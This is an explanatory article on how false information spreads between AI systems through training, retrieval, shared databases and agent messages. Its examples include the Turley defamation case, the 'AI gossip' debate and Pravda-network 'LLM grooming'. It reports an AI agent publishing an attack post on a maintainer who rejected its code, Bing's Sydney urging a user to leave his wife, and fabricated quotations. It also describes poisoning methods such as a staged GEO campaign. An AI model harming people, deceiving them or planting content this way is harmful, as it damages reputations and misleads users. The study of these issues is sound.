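# How false information passes from one AI system to another

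## How one AI system's output reaches another

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Some of what they produce is false. When people publish a false answer, search tools can find it and other AI systems can use it in their own answers. An early, well-documented example concerns Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University.

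In the week of 27 March 2023, Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and asked for at least five examples with newspaper quotations. ChatGPT gave five, three of which appeared to be false when Volokh checked them. One of those three named Turley. According to the answer, a former Georgetown student had accused him of harassment on a law-school trip to Alaska, and the answer quoted a Washington Post article of 21 March 2018. The newspaper could find no such article. Turley wrote in *Defamed by ChatGPT* (2023) that there had been no Alaska trip, that he had never worked at Georgetown, and that no one had accused him.

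On Monday 3 April, USA Today published a column in which Turley quoted the accusation and denied it. On Tuesday and Wednesday, Washington Post reporters put Volokh's exact question to two chatbots. The free version of ChatGPT refused to answer. Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the accusation and listed Turley's column among its sources. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), published that Wednesday, concluded that press coverage of the first error "appears to have led Bing to repeat the error". The link is uncertain because the report includes no test of the same question on Bing from before the column came out.

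### Where false output comes from

A model is trained on a corpus, a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, only the weights remain, and they do not contain the documents in their original form. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) points out that a model answering from its weights alone cannot attribute the answer to a particular page. To answer a question, the model again computes probabilities for the next token, picks one at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question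 can get different answers.

This procedure does not distinguish a true continuation from one that is only likely. Researchers call a confident false answer a hallucination, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucinations to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attributes them to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate text, and it makes errors wherever it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones. In the second, developers tune the model towards answers that score well, and the usual scoring gives "I don't know" no more credit than a mistake.

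If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*. Guessing therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", however small *p* is. Vempala proposes giving errors a negative score. If an error loses *k* points, guessing scores better on average only when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) is above zero, that is, when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 50% when the penalty is 1 point, or above 75% when the penalty is 3.

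The model could have produced false claims about Turley even if its training data contained no false information about him, although Turley suspected "garbage in, garbage out". Volokh asked for five entries with names, dates and quotations, and the model was likely to produce a list in that form whether or not its weights encoded five real cases.

### Retrieval and agents

Most chatbots now supplement their weights with retrieval, which means looking up documents when a question arrives and giving them to the model to answer from. The system turns the question into a search, fetches the highest-ranked passages, and pastes them into the model's context window, the text the model takes into account when answering. The model then predicts tokens as before and can attach citations. Developers added search to reduce made-up answers and bring in recent information. But it also makes answers depend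 on whatever the search returns, because the text in the context window influences them heavily. In Druck and Smith's simulations, the instructions told the model to use the supplied pages to answer thoroughly and to cite the ones it drew on, but not to check whether the pages were true.

Turley's column denying the accusation became a source for it, plausibly because the column repeated the accusation word for word and closely matched Volokh's question, which it also quoted. A model that repeats the accusation but leaves out the statement that it was false is using a correction as evidence for the claim it corrects.

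An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools. The model gets a goal and produces a line of text that stands for an action, such as a search, a computer command or a message. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context window, and the model produces the next action. When several agents work together, a message from one enters another's context window just as a web page would. Unless the developers have arranged for it, the message doesn't show whether the sending agent looked up a claim or made it up.

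### The four routes

A false claim can travel from one system to another through training, retrieval, a shared database, or direct messages. The times in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Route | What passes on | How long it takes | Who could see it happen | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Patterns from published text, now part of the weights | Months | The developer, in principle; outsiders hardly at all | Only in part: correcting the page leaves the model as it was |
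| Retrieval | The text of a page, for one answer | Minutes or days | Any user who opens the citations | Mostly, once the page changes and the search index catches up |
| Shared database | A stored note or record | Seconds after writing, or whenever a system next looks it up | Whoever runs the database, if it logs who wrote what | Yes for the entry, no for copies already taken |
| Direct messages | The text of a message | Seconds | Whoever keeps the agents' logs | Rarely in time: the receiving agent may already have acted |

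Training involves a delay because somebody must publish a page, a crawler must collect it, and a developer must filter the collection and train a model before the public can use that model. By then the page may be gone. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) discusses a likely case, in which several companies' chatbots produced hostile descriptions of the journalist Kevin Roose. The shared database is the least familiar route, though Druck and Smith describe an earlier simulation in which different models wrote to and retrieved from one database and grew more alike over time.

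Undoing a claim can also mean suppressing it, which is less precise than correcting it. 404 Media, a technology news site, later reported that ChatGPT failed when users asked about two law professors, one of them Turley.

### Two distinctions

ChatGPT invented its accusation by mistake. People also plant falsehoods, publishing them on purpose, perhaps across many pages, in the hope that AI systems will pick them up. Both kinds of falsehood can spread by the same routes, but someone who plants one can choose the topic, repeat the claim and try again when a filter catches it. A safeguard that works against accidental errors may therefore fail against a deliberate campaign. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) likewise urge researchers to distinguish deliberate campaigns from the mass of machine-written text that people publish for money.

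The other distinction, between transmission and a common source, is harder to apply. In a chain of transmission, one AI system makes a false claim and another adopts it because the first made it. But two systems may also make the same false claim because each learned it independently from a common source, such as a mistaken encyclopedia entry. The test is whether the second system would still make the claim without the first system's output.

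In the Turley case, Bing gave its answer one or two days after the column appeared, far too soon for a developer to have trained a model on it, so if the claim passed from ChatGPT to Bing, it did so through retrieval. The Post's test could not rule out that GPT-4, from the same company as the model behind ChatGPT, would have produced the same accusation without the column. A reader's comment under Turley's blog post is weak evidence against that possibility. The reader asked ChatGPT to explain the harassment claims against Turley and received a different story, about a lawsuit by a paralegal, so separate inventions need not agree in their details. However, the reader had asked a different question, and this is one anonymous comment. On balance, it seems more likely that Bing picked up the claim from the column. If so, Bing repeated the claim even though a person had noticed the error and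 published an accurate account of it in a national newspaper.

### How much new web text is machine-written

Training and retrieval both draw on the open web, so it matters how much of the web is written by language models. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of English-language pages from July 2026. They found signs of AI authorship or substantial AI editing in 10% of all the pages, and in 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

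The team drew 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web about once a month and is a major source of training text. It ran every page through Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted pages that scored 0.2 or more. The method's weakness is that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to the Pew Research Center's account of it, so the 35% figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages, which are not a random subset of the web.

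Dolezal and colleagues, a team from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford, also arrived at roughly 35%, using monthly samples of newly archived English pages up to May 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram, and they measured different periods. The figure from Dolezal and colleagues covers pages that were new in the first half of 2025, while Pew's combines more than three and a half years of publishing. If the share has risen over those years, it should be above 35% for pages from 2026 alone.

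Other estimates also show an increase. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that AI writes about half of newly published English articles, a share that has been flat since early 2025. Graphite is a marketing firm whose clients publish for search traffic. It averaged the results of three detectors over 55,400 pages, but counted only articles and listicles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reasonably cautions that many writers now use AI for an outline or a rewrite, which makes it harder to separate human from AI writing, as all these studies try to do.

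The largest study covers crawlable web pages of any age. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and used a statistical model to correct for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The English figure is about three times Pew's 10%, although the two estimates use the same archive and main detector and are only a month apart. Correcting for missed pages explains little of the gap. If a detector catches 72% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a raw count of 10% implies a true share of (10 − 1)/(72 − 1), or about 13%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the detector cut-off and in which pages each team counted; Visokay and colleagues left out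 pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Detectors have limits whatever the sample, but a fair reading of the four studies together seems to be that at least a third of new English pages, and possibly half, contain AI text.

AI-written pages are not necessarily false. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether months with more AI text also had a higher rate of factual errors, and found no significant relation (a correlation of −0.19, with *p* = 0.27). However, the test used about 33 monthly averages, so it could easily miss a modest effect.

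AI-generated text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate a share of 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links to them, which include small businesses and personal pages. Their estimate is 11.6% for the best-connected sites and about 6% for .edu and .gov addresses. Averages may therefore understate the exposure on obscure subjects, where a search may find only a few poor pages. The amount published also does not determine the amount retrieved. Graphite reports that AI-generated articles largely fail to appear in Google and ChatGPT, while Druck and Smith, who work at the same firm, classed 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in their June 2026 sample as AI-generated. Most of their questions asked for comparisons of things such as products and places, which attract marketing copy.

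### The two main views

Some researchers think that false claims now pass between AI systems much as rumours pass between people, only faster and with nobody checking. Krueger and Osler argue that chatbots gossip to one another as well as to their users, though without consciousness or motives. Others hold that thin or bad sources explain most of the errors that AI systems share, or that filtering by developers and search companies keeps machine-made errors from spreading far. The disagreement is largely about things that experiments can measure. They can test whether a model states a false claim from its training corpus as true and reasons from it, or whether the rest of the text outweighs the claim. They can also test whether search tools favour machine-written pages over human ones, whether connected agents spread a false claim or outvote it, and whether an error grows as systems copy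 it. Both sides also face the question of whether an observer who finds two systems making the same mistake can tell copying from a common source, and whether anyone can still withdraw the claim by then.

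## The view that chatbots gossip to one another

Krueger and Osler, two philosophers at the University of Exeter, set out the rumour-mill view in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2025. They agree with earlier writers that chatbot hallucinations are bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech that looks like a statement of fact but is produced without regard for whether it is true. A chatbot that gives a false answer is not lying, because it has no view of the world to misreport. Krueger and Osler add that "gossip" is often a better word when the text passes judgement on a person.

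### What counts as gossip

Krueger and Osler define gossip as involving a speaker, a hearer and an absent third party. The content also has to be "juicy", a term they take from the philosophers Mark Alfano and Brian Robinson, who set two conditions for it. The information must not be common knowledge, which rules out "Karen works for an insurance company". It also normally involves breaking a moral, legal, cultural, aesthetic or other norm. "Steve dresses like a toddler" meets this condition, but the news that someone has had a bad cold does not. Gossip can be favourable, but most of it is critical, and Krueger and Osler discuss only the critical kind.

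Gossip also tends to feel intimate. The hearer feels that the speaker chose it for them, and the two feel closer after sharing it. The definition doesn't require gossip to be false, and someone who passes it on may not know or care whether it is true.

Krueger and Osler call their definition of gossip thin, and a thicker one would be hard to apply to chatbots. In *Finding Truth Behind Backs and Through Grapevines*, Cuonzo defines gossip roughly as a claim about a person made by someone who would be reluctant to say it in front of that person. A chatbot has no such reluctance and would presumably give that person the same answer as anyone else. Cuonzo separates gossip from rumour, in which people repeat a claim without anyone taking "epistemic responsibility" for it, or vouching for its truth. A false claim that passes through several AI systems seems closer to rumour than to gossip.

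### The chatbots and Kevin Roose

In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. According to the software developer Simon Willison, it ran on a preview of GPT-4, about a month before OpenAI released that model. Kevin Roose, a technology reporter for The New York Times, tried the chatbot and at first liked it, because it could summarise news articles, find deals and help plan holidays. Then, in a two-hour conversation, it called itself Sydney, described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading propaganda, said it wanted to be free of its makers, told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The Times published his account on 16 February 2023 and put an image of the transcript on the next day's front page. The article went viral, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot severely.

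After that, friends and readers kept sending Roose screenshots of other chatbots that seemed unusually hostile to him, including some whose models had no connection with Bing. When asked "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?", they would often begin with his job and what he was known for, then criticize him. Google's Gemini answered that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs on his failings, accusing him of making Sydney feel "special and unique" and then manipulating it with flattery, sympathy or threats. The response ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". Roose told this second story in the Times in August 2024, and Krueger and Osler build their argument on it.

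AI researchers, including some who had worked on Bing, thought it likely that crawlers had collected the online discussion of Sydney and that other companies had then trained models on it. Those models would have come to associate Roose's name with the downfall of a well-known chatbot. The two articles are eighteen months apart, which is long enough for this to have happened.

Roose concluded that the chatbots "saw me as a threat". Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, quoted that line on his blog and rejected it. He thinks the hostile answers show only that hostility is the most common response to Roose's name on the internet. Krueger and Osler disagree. They know of no human commentator who had accused Roose of manipulating Sydney or of sensationalism, so they conclude that the chatbots must have got these judgements from somewhere other than people.

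Neither side gives a count of what people had written. "As far as we know" is weak support for a claim about everything posted online about a viral article. But Bjarnason's explanation isn't the only alternative, since a model can write a harsh verdict on a reporter even if its training data contained none about that reporter, much as ChatGPT could invent a case against Turley. Even by the researchers' account, most of what entered the training data was people's writing about Sydney, so the case alone does not prove that one chatbot took a judgement from another.

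### From the user to the second chatbot

The definition fits the exchanges between chatbots and Roose's friends fairly well. The chatbot was the speaker, a friend the hearer, and Roose the absent subject. Krueger and Osler concede that Roose could have been sitting beside the friend, and that a chatbot could not check. The answers moved from common knowledge to accusations of bad professional conduct, without proof.

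The difficulty for this view is that gossip is intimate, and chatbots lack the motives and feelings of human gossips. Anyone who asks about Roose might also expect to get the same answer as everybody else, so it would hardly be a confidence. Krueger and Osler reply that the design of chatbots encourages users to feel close to them and trust them. Companies give chatbots a chatty tone and put them in a window that looks like a messaging app. OpenAI and Google have added voice modes and memory features that adapt answers to what a user has said before. Google also lets people build customised versions of Gemini, such as an upbeat running coach. The trust matters because Alfano and Robinson argue that hearers need it in order to accept gossip. On this view, a user can feel intimacy with a chatbot even if the chatbot feels nothing.

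That reply does not apply to two chatbots, because neither is a user who could feel anything. Krueger and Osler concede that bots get no "kick" out of gossip and have no interest in bonding with other bots. They base the comparison on gossip's remaining features. The remarks about Roose were juicy and, on their reading, had been passing into other systems' training data behind his back. He found out only because people happened to ask. Krueger and Osler argue that exchange between bots can resemble human gossip in these respects without being identical to it.

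They then argue that chatbots' lack of motives is a reason for concern. People who gossip want the hearer to believe and like them, which limits what they are willing to say.

### Feral gossip

Krueger and Osler suggest that human gossip follows the rule "the juicier the better", but only up to a point. If someone passes on a wildly implausible story about a shared acquaintance, the hearer may well object that he is a difficult colleague but would never do *that*. The hearer may also feel less close to the speaker and begin to doubt other things the speaker has said. Krueger and Osler say that nothing comparable restrains exchanges between bots, and they call such gossip feral. They argue that it can keep growing more extreme and move quickly from one system to the next in the background.

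This argument contains three empirical claims: judgements about people spread from one AI system to another, the spread goes unnoticed, and the judgements grow harsher as they spread. Any one could be true without the others.

Krueger and Osler rely on the Roose case as evidence that gossip spreads from one chatbot to another. They also cite the cases of Turley, of an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT wrongly described as convicted of bribery, and of an American radio host whom it wrongly linked to embezzlement, but they present each as one chatbot misinforming people. They do not mention that Bing repeated the accusation against Turley and cited his column, although that episode is probably better evidence for their view than the Roose case.

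It is plausible that such spread often goes unnoticed, since outsiders can hardly observe the training route. Known cases cannot show how often this happens, because a case becomes known only when somebody notices it. Roose, a widely read reporter, was unusually likely to hear what chatbots wrote about him, while someone with no public profile might never find out.

The claim that gossip grows harsher as it passes between chatbots has the least evidence. Llama 3 was ruder about Roose than Gemini was, but nobody has shown that either model learned from the other, and the difference alone doesn't show that the gossip grew harsher as it spread. *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, the University of Exeter's press statement about the paper, nevertheless describes gossip between bots as something that "continues to embellish and exaggerate without being checked". VICE's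 *AI Chatbots Are Sharing Rumors About Real People, and There's No Oversight* is more cautious, saying that such gossip can grow harsher as it moves between systems. Experiments on repeated copying are needed to test whether it does.

Krueger and Osler also do not identify anything that would make one model favour the juicier version of another model's text. People retell juicy stories because it earns them attention and friendship, whereas a model learns to imitate its corpus, including the dull passages. People could introduce a bias towards juicier text by posting screenshots of the rudest answers and ignoring the mild ones, but then the chain would include humans.

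### How agents respond to one another's judgements

The claim that bots do not restrain one another can now be checked by direct observation, because AI agents have their own forums. Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, compared Moltbook, a Reddit-style site whose account holders are AI agents, with PTT, a large bulletin board used by people in Taiwan. They do not cite Krueger and Osler but define gossip similarly, counting a post as gossip if it judged a specific third party absent from the conversation, whether or not the information was common knowledge.

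The team took 1,500 random posts from each site and had a language model label them. With human celebrities left out, 13.8% of the PTT posts were gossip, compared with 2.3% of the Moltbook posts. But more than half of the Moltbook sample were automated posts about digital tokens, and without those the agents' figure rises to 5.3%. People therefore gossiped 2.6 to 6 times as often as the agents did.

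The replies differed more than the posts. Hua and colleagues found that someone disputed the opening judgement in 65.1% of the human threads, but in only 21.3% of the agent threads (13 of 61). After a first reply had agreed with the judgement, no challenge followed in 83.6% of the agent threads, compared with 44.7% of the human ones. Agent threads were shorter, which leaves less room for disagreement, but length does not explain the gap. Among threads with at least three relevant replies, someone disputed the judgement in 65.5% of the human threads and 27.8% of the agent ones.

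These numbers support a weaker version of the feral claim. Agents challenge one another, but much less often than people do. Hearsay was the sole source for no more than 1% of the gossip on either site. When agents judged other agents, they cited a quotation, log or other document in 36.8% of cases. People did so in 8.7% of comparable gossip, but nearly all of that was about partners and former partners, where people naturally report what they saw themselves.

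The agent sample is small, and the judge was a language model that may share the blind spots of the models whose text it judged. After the team corrected the labels using two human annotators' verdicts, challenges were still 1.5 to 3.6 times as frequent in human threads as in agent threads. The labels recorded agreement and disagreement, but not whether a judgement was true or became more extreme as the thread went on. Agreement within a thread also does not mean that an agent repeated the judgement elsewhere.

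### Technosocial harms

Krueger and Osler's other main concept is technosocial harm, the damage that gossip does. They call it technosocial because it affects a person's social world and crosses between online and offline life. Gossip harms its subject through what other people think of them, and the subject may never have used a chatbot. By contrast, if a chatbot recommends eating rocks and a user does so, the harm begins with the user, even if the user's family suffers later. The idea comes from Krueger and Osler's earlier work on "technosocial niches", by which they mean communities such as forums, messaging groups and online games that have their own norms and shape what their members do offline.

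The most direct harm is to reputation. Turley, the mayor and the radio host all faced false accusations of serious misconduct, and the last two turned to defamation law. Blacklisting may follow, as when an employer, lender or landlord asks a chatbot about an applicant, gets an unflattering answer and quietly chooses somebody else. Krueger and Osler suggest that this could have happened to Roose if he had not written publicly about what the chatbots produced. As evidence that automated judgements already affect such decisions, they cite a lawsuit by a group of American renters against SafeRent, whose software scored prospective tenants. SafeRent settled and agreed to stop using the algorithm, but the dispute was about discriminatory scoring, not gossip.

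The third kind of harm is shame, which Krueger and Osler illustrate with a case that doesn't involve AI. A man in his thirties had been in prison briefly as a juvenile and had written about it at the time. He later found that anyone who searched for his name could learn of it, and he lost jobs and relationships as a result. The information was true. Krueger and Osler expect AI gossip to make such cases more common, and they list anxiety, isolation and depression among the likely effects on the people it is about.

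A case from February 2026 comes closer to gossip between chatbots. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes what happened after he rejected code that an agent named MJ Rathbun had submitted to matplotlib, a widely used programming library he helps maintain. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a post attacking him by name, and he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took its side. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story using quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot invented the quotations because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI crawlers.

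It was at first unclear how far the agent had acted alone. Its operator later came forward and claimed to have been completely hands-off. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's interview *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says this is more likely than not. He points to a log showing 59 hours of continuous activity, of which the attack took up an hour or two.

Shambaugh's experience shows that an AI system can damage the reputation of someone who is not famous. It is weaker evidence of gossip between bots. The other system invented quotations, which journalists published, rather than repeating the agent's accusations. The blacklisting is still only a fear. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes his worry that a future employer will ask ChatGPT to review his application, and that it will find the post and report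 that he is "a prejudiced hypocrite". ChatGPT would get the post through retrieval rather than training.

Krueger and Osler also foresee people deliberately feeding gossip to bots so that the bots pass it on to other users and other systems. A film star's publicist might plant a flattering story before a premiere, or an enemy might plant a damaging one. As an example, they cite a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC that up to 1,000 suspected bots had amplified false and inflammatory posts about Sikhs in Canada. But accounts can repost a message on command without a language model, and such a campaign can work without any AI system adopting a claim.

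### What the word "gossip" adds

Krueger and Osler defend calling these examples "gossip" even though terms such as "misinformation", "slander" and "bad-mouthing" are available. They argue that the boundaries between such terms are blurred for human speech too, and that a label is justified if it is useful. They think "gossip" draws attention to social harms that the usual concern with false beliefs leaves out, and helps users recognise such output and treat it with suspicion. They compare it to the choice of "bullshit" over "hallucination", because "bullshit" implies that the people who designed the system are responsible, while "hallucination" suggests a malfunction that nobody could help.

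The strongest argument for the word "gossip" is probably that gossip need not be false, a point its proponents make only in passing. A fact-checker can establish that Turley never went on a trip to Alaska with Georgetown students, but not whether Roose's "focus on sensationalism" overshadows his analysis. The claim about Roose could still make a reporter lose work, and a developer who filtered out only false statements would let it through.

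However, the word "gossip" implies human motives, even when Krueger and Osler disown them. They write of Roose that the chatbots "perceived him as a threat" and that "their annoyance spread" from one bot to the next, which makes it sound as if the two had observed the transmission. The definition of gossip cannot establish that transmission occurred, because a chatbot that disparages Roose to a user meets every condition whether its model learned the remark from another chatbot, learned it from a hostile human commentator or made it up.

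## The view that weak sources are to blame

Chatbots made by different companies can give the same false answer without having learned it from one another. If each searches the web and the same inaccurate page keeps ranking near the top, each will probably repeat the error. On this view, the errors come from what people have published or failed to publish, and from how search tools rank it. The remedy would be better sources, and there would be no need to suppose that errors pass from one AI system to another.

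### The pilot who never existed

A data void is a topic with so little reliable text that a few bad pages dominate the search results. The term comes from research on search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that use retrieval. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives a good example. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which rates news sites and catalogues false claims.

On 17 January 2025, Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Russian state media then circulated a story that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's Defence Command told NewsGuard that several of its employees had that name, but none was an F-16 instructor or had any connection to the story. Chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated the story as fact.

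Until that week, the only person by that name mentioned online was an obscure Danish immigrant to the United States in the nineteenth century. Because the pilot didn't exist, few other pages contained the name, and a search for it would return the false reports first. People in Russia had written the story and both chatbots could find it, so neither had to get it from the other.

The same chatbots did much better where reliable text was plentiful. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians at Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. DeepSeek repeated the Chinese government's position.

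Changes in the chatbots also fit this view. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes how, in the year to August 2025, developers gave chatbots web access and made them less inclined to refuse questions. Both changes made some answers more useful but also spread more falsehoods. If the models' weights were the main problem, web access should have reduced the falsehoods. This evidence is only suggestive, because a chatbot that refuses less often will make more mistakes even if its sources stay the same.

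### LLM grooming and the Pravda network

Some people fill data voids on purpose. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, described "LLM (large language model) grooming", the practice of seeding the web with false stories for AI systems to find. Its example was the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites launched in April 2022. The French agency Viginum, which exposed the network in 2024, says an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, with addresses such as NATO.News-Pravda.com.

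The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and do no original reporting. They write and link their pages so that they rank higher in search results. The American Sunlight Project estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year, extrapolating from their average output over 48 hours. Few people read them. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers.

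That mismatch is the main evidence that the Pravda network's articles are meant for machines. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, also told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives "can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is better known for a separate set of fake local news sites, and his remark does not establish what the network's operators intend.

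The stories could reach a chatbot through training or through retrieval. Developers can exclude the sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the development of a multilingual model, reports that the team removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Blocking the sites is only a partial defence, because the operators keep adding new domains and the original stories remain available elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used the sites as references, so the network's claims can also reach a chatbot through a page that developers trust.

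### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts used three kinds of prompt for each claim: an "innocent" one that asked about it neutrally, a "leading" one that assumed it was true, and a "malign" one designed to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of their answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no useful response in 18%.

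The Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* then published a smaller test with a very different result, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They adapted five questions from NewsGuard's report and wrote three about broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. The other five closely followed very specific stories on Pravda sites, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Because answers vary by chance, they asked each chatbot every question in four separate instances in Manchester and four in Bern.

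| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating or supporting the false claim | 151 (about 33%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two teams found the network's links at fairly similar rates. They disagree mainly about how often chatbots endorse the claims, probably in large part because they questioned the chatbots and scored the answers differently.

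A third of NewsGuard's prompts, 150 in all, were malign. If half of them produced false answers, they would account for about half of all the false answers. But the chatbots did not always have to be tricked. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten explained a ban that never happened. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, had never been available in Ukraine.

NewsGuard also scored an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for mixing false answers with ones that flagged a claim as disinformation, and for not publishing all its prompts. NewsGuard's written rules do put clear rebuttals in a separate category, so the first criticism applies best to hedged answers. Leaving out hedged answers could also make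 the 5% figure too low. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim, a third treated the sites as part of a range of "conflicting reports".

Other differences matter less. The three easy questions in the smaller study lowered its rate, but even if all the errors came from the other ten, the rate on those was only 21 in 320, or 6.6%. The choice of chatbots probably isn't the main reason either. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, ChatGPT repeated false claims 40% of the time, Copilot 36.67% and Gemini 16.67%. ChatGPT and Copilot had done far better in the April study, but Gemini's rate there was only slightly lower, at 13.5%.

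Timing may have played some part, because NewsGuard had published its rebuttals by 22 April and a chatbot with web search could have found them when asked one of the five borrowed questions. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda, since both teams chose questions they expected to cause trouble.

### What the data-void explanation covers

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, rather than successful grooming, explain their results. They argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda sites in response to all kinds of questions. Instead, 14 of the 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's narrow questions and 20 in answers to the team's own very specific ones. This is good evidence that chatbots cite the network mostly when they can find little else.

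The study is weaker evidence about why chatbots get the facts wrong. Only four of the answers citing Pravda sites used them to support a false claim, so the other 17 of the 21 false answers need another explanation. By the study's percentages, Gemini gave 14 of those 21, yet nearly all the links to the Pravda network came from Copilot. Gemini may have relied on other bad pages or on its weights, or it may have guessed. The team acknowledges that it cannot rule out hallucination, but points out that several chatbots failed on the same questions and that none invented web addresses.

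The data-void and grooming explanations can also both be true. The team replies that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda network translates everything it can. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not its operators intend to. Grooming that works through training could also leave no citations to count, and testing for it requires planting false documents in a training corpus.

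All 13 questions were in English, which has an unusually good supply of reliable text. Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The 5% rate may be too low for those languages.

### A fake fitness tracker

AI systems can also pick bad pages over good ones. On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed an industry insider promoting a fitness tracker he had made up, the Apollo-9. He used a program for generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of publishing material so that AI systems will find and recommend it. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) lists "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life" among the device's features.

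City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes the steps. The insider typed in the false details, and the program wrote more than a dozen articles, adding satisfied customers and a rating that ranked the Apollo-9 tracker first in the industry. It posted two of the articles through accounts set up in advance. Two hours later, he asked an AI model how good the Apollo-9 was, and the model quoted the articles. He posted eleven more over the next three days, then asked major models to recommend a smart health bracelet. Two of them listed the Apollo-9 prominently.

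His first question was about a data void, because no honest page about the Apollo-9 could exist. His later request was about fitness trackers, which real companies sell and people review. The models had plenty of genuine material, but 13 articles were still enough to get an imaginary product onto the list. A shortage of reliable text cannot explain that result, but the wider claim that bad pages rank well can.

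The demonstration is limited as evidence because CCTV staged it for a programme about dishonest businesses and did not name the two models. *How a Fake Fitness Tracker Became an AI ‘Top Pick’* (Jungco, 2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post's report, adds that ByteDance said such systems had not affected its Doubao chatbot, and that Alibaba said much the same about its Qwen model's reasoning.

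### Two tests from August 2026

Chatbots seem to have improved since NewsGuard's first audit of the Pravda network. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a trial that the American broadcaster and NewsGuard ran in mid-July. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. They put all 30 to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three display above their links.

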